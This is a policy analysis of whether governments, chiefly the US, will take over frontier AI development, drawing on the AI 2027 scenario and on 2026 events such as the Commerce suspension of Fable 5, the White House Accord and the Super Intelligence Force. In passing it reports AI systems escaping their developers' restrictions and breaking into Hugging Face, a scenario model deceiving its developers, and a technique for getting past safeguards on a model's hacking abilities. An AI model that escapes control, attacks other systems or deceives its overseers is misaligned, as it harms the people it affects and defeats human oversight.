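A visible jump in AI's abilities is the most general trigger, since it also makes the others more alarming. But the most advanced models may not be visible. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best model for its own research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that only 200 employees and 50 government officials know everything it can do. Officials can also get used to steady progress. When OpenBrain's AI makes its research two or three times faster, White House officials find the speedup easy to dismiss as the equivalent of having good personal assistants. They don't grasp what is happening until August 2027, two months after research becomes ten times faster.

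By 2024, fear of China had already led the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, a recommendation recounted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to debate such a programme seriously only in 2026 or 2027. But an advisory body can recommend a programme years before Congress is ready to pay for it, and a comfortable American lead would make this one seem less urgent.

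The same fear can also make a government leave the leading company alone. In the scenario, the president's advisers argue in February 2027 that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In October, the main argument against pausing the suspect model is that China is only two months behind. Officials who fear losing a race may prefer to help the leading company and delay taking control until its lead is either secure or gone.

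The theft of a model's weights is a more specific trigger. Aschenbrenner thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese infiltration of the AI labs will be a major factor in starting the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of security at American AI developers, found severe vulnerabilities, including reliance on Chinese manufacturers for key data centre components. But officials can react only to a theft they know about. In *AI 2027*, a monitoring system happens to detect the transfer of the weights, while spies have been passing on research secrets for years. Even a detected theft need not lead to a government takeover. The investigators wanted the security problems fixed whether or not the country launches a national project, and the government could help fix them while leaving decisions about training to the company.

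A serious incident could be a disaster or a convincing demonstration that one could happen. If a model helped terrorists make a weapon, officials would have to respond, but evidence that a model is deceiving its developers is much easier to dispute. In the *AI 2027* scenario, researchers have several warning signs that could each have an innocent explanation, and the company's leaders use this uncertainty to justify continuing. Officials without their own technical staff would have to rely largely on the company to judge the danger.

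In *AI 2027*, public pressure works mainly through Congress. After the leak, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and members of Congress subpoena officials and OpenBrain's executives. The public learns about the model only through the leak. Before then, the government tries to calm people with job training and unemployment insurance. Unlike the other triggers, public anger may also make a government less willing to join AI development. Many legislators in the scenario want to stop AI altogether, and a government that took over an unpopular project would become responsible for it. Employees can also apply pressure. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after staff protest.

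Even an alarmed government may not be able to do what it wants immediately. It could use the Defense Production Act to take computing power from OpenBrain's rivals and give it to OpenBrain, raising the company's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. But if the rivals' chief executives resisted, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect "a huge political and legal nightmare". They suggest the government might be able to buy the executives' cooperation, in which case how quickly it could step in would depend partly on the companies.

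### The case that governments are too slow

If AGI comes soon, governments may not have time to get involved. Campos (2022), in *AGI timelines in governance*, compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. In the earlier case, he gave an 85% chance that an organisation that was already trying to build AGI would be the one to succeed, and a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong effects. In the later case, he gave an 80% chance that some governments would be in the race themselves.

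The argument is that governments would be slow both to make policy and to build a frontier laboratory. Campaigners have to win over the public before politicians, who respond to voters, will act, and officials then have to write and enforce the rules. Existing companies have spent years accumulating code, staff and practical knowledge, so a government that started from nothing could not catch up in two or three years.

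The second part is a good reason to doubt that a new government laboratory will build AGI before 2030, but a weaker objection to a project that uses existing companies, which is what Aschenbrenner expects. The 70% refers to strong effects, by which Campos meant something like forcing companies to disconnect their best models from outside networks during training. A government could fail to do that and still be a large customer, a tester and a source of security staff.

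One reply is that states can fund and direct a technology without running their own programme, as they already do with cyber weapons. Private contractors do much of the development in the United States, and some other states use criminals, but governments were behind the most serious attacks, such as Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. A state could similarly pay an AI company to build military models under conditions the state sets.

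This shows that governments can take part sooner than the slow-policy argument suggests, but not that they can control training in time. States had many years to build up their cyber forces, and a government that pays a company to go faster may just make AGI arrive sooner. A political objection is that governments can sometimes act boldly on an issue few people are watching, but tend to do the minimum that satisfies voters and powerful companies once it becomes prominent, as AI now has. A serious enough crisis might overcome this, as it did with Covid, but it would have to come early enough.

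Another reply is that even if politicians are slow, security officials may recognise what AGI means sooner, because their job is to think about foreign threats and the balance of power. They could also start without new laws, by visiting the leading laboratories and asking to follow their progress informally. The companies would have good reason to agree, because the government could use existing laws on exports and military technology to make trouble for them if they refused.

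Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, supports half of this argument. He warned in May 2025 that the country might have only three years to act, with nationalisation as a possible measure if necessary, and he describes legislators as unprepared for AGI. That doesn't show that security officials are well prepared. Officials also have to act on what they notice. The government had a committee on uranium from 1939, but for months it ignored a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was inevitable. Security officials can arrange briefings and guards with money they already have, but they need Congress to approve the trillions of dollars in Aschenbrenner's prediction, and both Campos and Beall expect Congress to be late.

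### How the date of AGI changes the forecast

Two people can agree completely about how slow governments are and still disagree about whether they will enter in time, because they expect AGI in different years. The calculation is simple:

time to spare = date of AGI − date of alarm − reaction time

The illustrative numbers below assume that officials became alarmed at the start of 2025. In the middle column, the government needs five years from then to take charge of a project. In the last column, it needs two years, about the time between Einstein's warning about the atomic bomb and a full-scale effort to build one.

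| AGI arrives in | Five-year reaction: entry in 2030 | Two-year reaction: entry in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | Early entry, five years before AGI | Early entry, eight years before AGI |
| 2030 | Late entry, with months to spare at best | Late entry, three years before AGI |
| 2028 | No entry before AGI, two years too late | Late entry, one year before AGI |

A government that takes five years to react enters early, late or not at all, depending only on when AGI arrives. When officials become alarmed matters just as much. If they became alarmed only in late 2026, even a two-year reaction would last until late 2028.

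The table uses a fixed date for when officials become alarmed. If they react instead to what AI can do, as they mostly do in *AI 2027*, a delay in AGI also delays their alarm. If they always become alarmed three years before AGI and need five years to respond, they will be two years too late whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2035. A later AGI date helps only if governments use the extra years to prepare, or if slower progress gives them a longer warning.

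Governments will probably act partly through gradual preparation and partly in response to a shock. They can pass laws, train staff and approve budgets before anyone is alarmed, and they will have done more of this by 2035 than by 2028. But they will probably put off the most drastic decisions until a shock, and the faster AI progresses, the less time they will have afterward. In *AI 2027*, the government goes from its first serious briefing to joint oversight in eight months, which is very fast for a government, but AI research becomes ten times faster after four months.

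How quickly the government can act also depends on what it is trying to do. It can sign a contract or send security staff to a company within months, while taking charge of training and acquiring the model could take years. If AGI arrives in 2028, the smaller steps are still quite feasible. A government-led project would require the United States to move faster than it did on the atomic bomb, unless officials were alarmed well before late 2026.

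## What governments had done by the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the US government had threatened one AI company with legal compulsion and had in effect forced it to withdraw its two newest models. But it had not taken charge of a frontier training run, and there is no public sign that it had acquired a frontier model's weights. China's government was more involved in its country's AI industry, while the EU and the UK had mostly paid for computers and tested models built by others.

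### Science models and military contracts

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and uses them to train AI models for research. The executive order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed agreements to take part.

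Genesis is structured more like a government-led project than anything else the United States has done. The department can decide when to train a model on its own machines, and it can keep the result. But the models are for fields such as fusion and materials science, and companies still build the most capable general-purpose models.

The Department of Defense became a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a hub for generative AI. Its AI office has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office, because Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the office's programmes and contracts continue as before.

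One of these contracts led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the models it bought "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Pentagon officials warned that they might use the Defense Production Act against the company. In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

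The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about who should build the next one. If the government had forced Anthropic to train a version without the two limits and hand it over, the case would have resembled a project under legal compulsion. Instead, the government stopped being a customer and so had less access to Anthropic's models than before.

### The June suspension of Fable 5

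On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Three days later, he issued NSPM-11, a national security memorandum whose measures include a reserve of outside experts. A president can use such documents to direct federal agencies, but not to give officials powers over private companies that no law provides. When the government acted against two models a week later, it relied on export law.

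On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the more powerful model underneath it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

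Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable's users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had raised the concern, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic answered that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could probably draw similar abilities out of models the government had left alone, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

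Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal basis for the June letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can write confidentially to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence to export something. The June letter was such a letter, and it cited two provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. The other is part of a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

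The regulation fit the letter poorly. It concerns certain users in certain countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Commerce also had to treat access to a model as an export. Inside the United States, an export requires the company to "release" technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions. But its rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. One company sued on 23 June.

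The order had a stronger legal basis for one small group, the foreign employees who work directly with the weights. They probably do receive controlled technology, so the government may be able to require a licence for each of them. Since the leading laboratories employ many foreigners, a government could use export law to slow a company's research considerably, even without any authority over training.

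On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "Anthropic has worked with the US government to address risks". He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, after the company had added new safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

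For 18 days, the government had something like a veto over who could use an Anthropic model. It got this power only after the company had released the model, and it gained no say over the company's next training run.

Before this episode, the NSA was already part of a group that the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 to test models for national security risks. Intelligence agencies have since tested models before release, which lets officials learn earlier what a model can do. Officials need a separate power to act on that knowledge, and in June the only one available rested on an awkward reading of export law.

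### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, several of OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their restrictions, and in July some broke into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. The White House responded with a voluntary Accord, which the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their own boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

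The companies got their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
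- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The Accord ranks below government testing on the scale of participation because an auditor hired by the company is a weaker check than a government tester, and because the Accord gives officials no right to stop anything.

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's research chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Its job is to coordinate federal agencies and to write a report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and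 the federal government's role. It will not be a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* makes clear.

Clayton's statements so far suggest that the report will not recommend a larger role for the state, though it could. He has rejected a pause in development and thinks that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with harm from AI. The Force's charter requires it to address threats while preventing overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. That task force will coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI, according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell. It will also be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's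 group.

### Whether any US step was a government-led project

The table applies the two-part test for a government-led project to each step.

| US step | Degree of participation | Decides on training? | Acquires the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Leads work on scientific models | Only for its own models | Only its own models |
| Pentagon contracts, from July 2025 | Buys access | No | No |
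| Warning about the Defense Production Act, February 2026 | None, since the government did not carry it out | No | No |
| Executive order and NSPM-11, June 2026 | Directs federal agencies | No | No |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Blocks access to finished models | No | No |
| Testing by intelligence agencies | Tests models before release | No | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promises | No | No |
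| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinates and advises | No | No |

None of these steps, alone or together, amounted to joining the development of a frontier model, because none gave the government a copy of the weights or authority over a company's training run. The government had used its coercive power only on finished products.

### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

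The Chinese state takes part in AI development as an owner, an investor and an employer. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. In January 2025 the government launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, and several city governments have put money into the developer Zhipu. State-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also train their own models. Those models could pass the two-part test, but China's strongest systems have come mainly from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The government has a great deal of informal power over these companies, so it might be able to direct their training quickly and without announcing it, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

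The EU's direct role in building AI is mostly to provide computing power. It co-owns several supercomputers that researchers and companies can use. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, far fewer than OpenAI had by the end of that year. The EU also helps to pay for OpenEuroLLM, a project by about 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open language models. The project's budget is around €37 million, and Anthropic spends more than that on compute each day.

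The UK's strongest role is in testing. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading companies' models before release, with the companies' agreement. As a result, British officials know more about frontier models than those of almost any other government. The government also paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 advanced chips, and in 2025 it set aside up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. But it has very little control over frontier models. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is owned by an American company.

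### What the new Congress might do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Many of them want the government to have more power over AI companies. Their plans so far would let the government test models, block them or halt their development, but none would have it lead a project of its own.

Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a hostile blog post that relays reporting by Reuters, describes several US proposals for government control over AI. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies appeal to a federal court. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down an AI product. Abdul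 El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories and order a pause.

The most drastic bill would pause all work on any AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an article against such bills, notes that the bill has had neither a hearing nor a vote. If it passed, the government would have a very strong veto over training, but it could acquire a company's models only if the company broke the pause and forfeited its assets as a penalty.

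None of these bills is likely to become law over Trump's objection. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Projections soon after the election gave Democrats a little over 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, with two Senate races undecided. The bipartisan bill on unsafe releases has the best chance, because Republican leaders helped write it.

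Public ownership has at least verbal support in both parties. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that he was open to government stakes in the leading AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and that Anthropic did not take part. A minority stake would still leave decisions about training to the company.

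A financial crisis could lead to fuller government ownership, as it did with General Motors in 2009, but several Democrats are trying to prevent this. House members introduced a resolution in October against any rescue of insolvent AI companies, including through injections of public capital, and Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar one in the Senate. The House resolution would not be binding, as Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) notes, and politicians who oppose rescues in good times sometimes vote for them in a crash. Still, this opposition comes from members of the party that is most willing to control AI companies.

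### The United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and were due to meet again in mid-December. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that a human should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that the two countries would create some joint safety mechanisms, but he gave few details (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

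None of this involves building AI together, or even limiting what either country builds. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two governments are willing to talk about accidents and weapons while each tries to stay ahead. If either enters frontier development in the next few years, it will probably do so alone.

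### How the dated predictions have done

Only two of the main predictions had come due by 4 December 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China starts to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | Failed, as far as outsiders can tell |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon gives the leading developer more contracts | Late 2026 | Partly right |
| Aschenbrenner: officials ask whether the US needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
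| *AI 2027*: officials join a committee that oversees the leading company | October 2027 | Not yet due |
| Metaculus median: a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI begins | February 2028 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: the US government has some form of AGI project | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Campos: if AGI comes before 2030, national policy probably has no strong effects | 2030 | Not yet due, but June 2026 counts against it |
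| Manifold: the government nationalises a top US laboratory (65%) | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Workshop: a government-led project builds the first AIR-10 (34%, if it comes first in the US by 2035) | End of 2035 | Not yet due |

Judging by public evidence, the prediction about China was wrong, because China's leading developers are still separate companies that compete with each other. A secret programme could exist, but in the scenario the best researchers move into one collective over the following year, and outsiders would probably notice that.

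*AI 2027* correctly predicted the direction of the Pentagon's involvement with AI. The military bought more from AI companies and spread their models through its workforce. However, *AI 2027* described a close relationship with one leading developer, and in reality the Pentagon blacklisted one of the leaders.

Metaculus forecasters evidently did not count the Genesis Mission as a large AGI project, even though the order that launched it compared it with the Manhattan Project. Eleven months after the launch, their median date for such a project was still in 2028. This makes sense, since the programme aims at scientific discovery.

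The suspension of Fable 5 is the best evidence against the view that governments are too slow. Campos expected officials to need public support and new laws first, but the Commerce Department sent one letter and the models were offline the same evening. It could move that fast because it was only forbidding something, whereas running a project would take money and staff. The government also gave up its control within three weeks, so the policy's effect was strong but brief.

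Some of the shocks that were expected to bring the government into frontier AI development have now happened, at least in a mild form. AI systems have escaped their developers' control and attacked another company. In November Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid allegations about a relationship with a Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI attack led to a voluntary Accord and a task force, and the resignation came just as Commerce was tightening its chip rules. Neither event led the government to take over a laboratory or a training run.

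This is modest evidence that a US government-led project will not begin before 2028. The summer's incidents harmed few people, and larger shocks could still change officials' minds. But the administration mainly fears losing the lead to China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said when Trump appointed him, and as long as American companies are ahead, that fear gives officials little reason to take over from them. The atomic bomb project took a little over two years to go from Einstein's warning to a full-scale effort, and almost three to come under the Army's control. If the summer of 2026 turns out to have been a similar warning, an equally fast response would put the government in charge between late 2028 and mid-2029, at the end of Aschenbrenner's window or after it.

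## What a government that enters late can take over, and how fast

The Commerce Department took two models offline with a single letter. To take charge of building a model, a government also needs money, chips, electricity, the weights, and people who know how to train it. It could get some of these within days, but others take years to create, so a government that enters late will mostly have to use what companies have already built.

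### Legal authority

The most obvious legal tool in the United States is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes two quite different powers that Title I gives the president:

- He can put a government order at the front of a company's queue. Agencies do this regularly, including for software, and the power is well established. For AI, it means faster access to the same product that other customers buy.
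- He can make a company accept a contract, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but it remains largely untested.

The main dispute is whether the Defense Production Act lets the president compel a company to supply something it does not already make. Some agencies think it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. Federal regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government's best argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

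A model that nobody has trained yet is clearly a new product, so Title I is weakest when a late government wants a company to build AIR-10. It may work better for computing power, which cloud companies already sell. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* raises the possibility, in a footnote, that the president could take so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether he could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

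The president could sign an order in a day. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest, since refusing is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which judges can sometimes do within days. No court has ruled on such an order against an AI company. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026 but apparently dropped the threat the same week, according to Lawfare. Such a threat may still be useful, because a company that can't predict how a court would rule has a reason to settle.

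A president who plans to use Title I in 2028 also needs Congress to keep renewing the Act. The extension in force in February 2026 ran only through September. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still directing money under the Act to a gas pipeline in late October, but the power to fund a company is separate from the power to compel one.

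A contract with a willing company is faster because nobody has to win in court first and the company's managers and staff have agreed to do the work. Agreements between several companies are slower. In June 2026, President Trump used another part of the Act to let munitions makers work together in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. This had taken nine months to arrange, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, and it only allowed the companies to start working on their supply problems. Rival AI laboratories in a consortium would probably need similar protection, unlike a single contractor.

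Informal pressure can be faster still. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos without any specific authority to block it. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though this would have hurt its relationship with the government. But a company that will delay a release to keep officials happy may not be willing to hand over its most valuable asset just to keep them happy.

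### Money

The cost to a government depends mainly on whether it hires a developer or buys one. A hired developer can keep paying for most of its own training, as it does now. Buying a company is much more expensive. Anthropic's share sale could value it at $1.5 trillion, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The buyer would also have to honour or break the company's long-term commitments. Those commitments alone exceed the roughly $730 billion that three years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP would cost today.

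A market crash would lower the price of taking over an AI company. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a takeover in that situation. But investors are unlikely to abandon a company that seems to be months away from AIR-10, so a government that enters late would probably not get the discount.

Congress can approve huge sums within weeks, as it did for Covid, but it usually moves much more slowly. The 2027 budget year began on 1 October 2026. By the end of that month, the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate had not completed any, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December.

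The president has some freedom in spending money that Congress has already approved. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. In October 2026 the administration planned to spend Defense Production Act money on fuel refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). A president could pay for an AI contract or some extra power the same way, but could hardly buy a trillion-dollar company.

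A takeover can also cut off the company's income. According to an analysis that Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If the government acquires a model and keeps it secret, the company loses those sales. Unless the government replaces the money within months, the company will have less to spend on its next model.

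### Chips and electricity

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much computing power a US national project could assemble by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would pool private companies' chips, spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo projects did at their peak, and have all the political support it needed.

Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate how much computation the project could do. The first starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, which matches the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP. They assume that a fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their peak rate, they perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second method extrapolates Nvidia's sales in the United States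 and assigns all the chips to the project. That gives about 27 million H100-equivalents, which could perform roughly 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their final estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations, around 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

The 27 million chips would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts if new chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. The table compares the project with what private companies have, using Epoch AI's figures.

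| | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| National project at the end of 2027 | 27 million | 7.4 GW |
| The five leading US laboratories together, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | not estimated |
| OpenAI, all sites, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.9 GW |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre running in September 2026 | not estimated | 0.95 GW |

If the government put all the chips in one place, the site would use nearly eight times as much power as Colossus 2. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it would be the hardest to supply with power. Spreading the training over several sites would make it easier to get enough power.

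Power plants above 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. A government that started building one 36 months before AIR-10 would finish about two years after it. Berg and Ho therefore expect the project to use electricity that others have already arranged. Developers had planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. It could also requisition power for a large site at either Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania. Bringing Abilene up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity, and doing the same at Homer City would take about 6% of Pennsylvania's.

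The data centres themselves take less time to build. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, though people in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for such a project.

Berg and Ho's estimate is a poor guide to what a government that starts late could do. They assumed three years of spending, but a project that began in December 2026 would have only one year before the end of 2027. Companies would buy most of the 27 million chips anyway. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling existing resources in one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. A government that starts late could still get that gain if it could obtain the chips from their owners, mainly the big cloud companies, whose other customers would lose service.

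In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, thinks that new chip orders take months or years to fill, while a laboratory could start using computing capacity taken from someone else within weeks if it has the people to set it up.

More chips would not speed everything up, because developers usually test their methods on a series of smaller runs before a very large one, and some of those tests depend on the results of others. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might persuade a government to start a project while also cutting off its chip supply. But a government that only wants to finish a company's training run may not need any extra chips, since it can leave the run where it is and take over decisions about it.

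### The weights and their security

Copying a model's weights is quick once the company agrees or a court upholds an order. A half-trained model is harder to move, because the new team also needs the company's code and data, and has to set up its chips to continue training.

Existing contracts may not give a government the right to any of this. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said no when asked in a public question session whether the company's government contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She added, "We control which models we deploy". Unless a government secures such a right years in advance, it will have to negotiate for it when the model is most valuable.

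Protecting the weights takes much longer than copying them. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, sets out what a national project would need, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Their list includes a new data centre designed for security, components that China has not tampered with, and staff who are not working for a foreign power. They also want tested methods of controlling the model, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group can use the system unchecked.

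A government could post guards, restrict access and monitor the network within weeks. But the Harrises warn that "security can't be bolted on later", because moving the supply chain to the United States would take years and chips can't be redesigned quickly. Many of the other measures need months to years of research. A government that takes over an existing data centre three months before AIR-10 therefore has to accept the hardware already inside.

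A government that enters late also can't undo past thefts. The Harrises believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Outsiders can't easily check this, since many of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has redactions. If they are right, a late takeover might secure a model whose earlier versions China already has.

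### The organisation around the model

A project also needs people and rules that can stop it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features. She does not estimate how long each would take to set up, so the times in the last column of the table are rough judgements based on what each feature requires.

| Feature | What it requires | Could a government add it in the last three months? |
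|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and when a model shows a listed ability | Yes, though good tests for those abilities take longer |
| Pauses | Risk limits, and checkpoints where staff must show that it is safe to continue | Yes, with crude limits |
| Board | Technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block a training run | Only if Congress passes the law in time |
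| Audit and risk monitoring | Teams separate from the people who manage the risks | Partly, if enough experts are available |
| Geopolitics division | Staff who track rival countries and plan for crises | Partly |
| Verification | Technology for checking international agreements, possibly built into chips | No |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI researchers may do, approved by the board | The rules, but hardly any testing of them |

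The reporting system has an encouraging precedent. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a network for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The board is the most important feature for a government that enters late to prepare early. Without legal authority, its members could only advise the officials who run the project, and those officials would have little time to listen if they thought AIR-10 was three months away. Congress could create the board before there is a project for it to oversee.

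### Staff

On the day Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the economist Tyler Cowen listed the constraints on the US government in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026). The government needs the leading companies to stay in business and keep ahead of China. Foreigners make up a significant share of the companies' best staff, and the order had just made foreign staff harder to recruit. Cowen also claims that the government cannot nationalise the companies "and then proceed to run them effectively".

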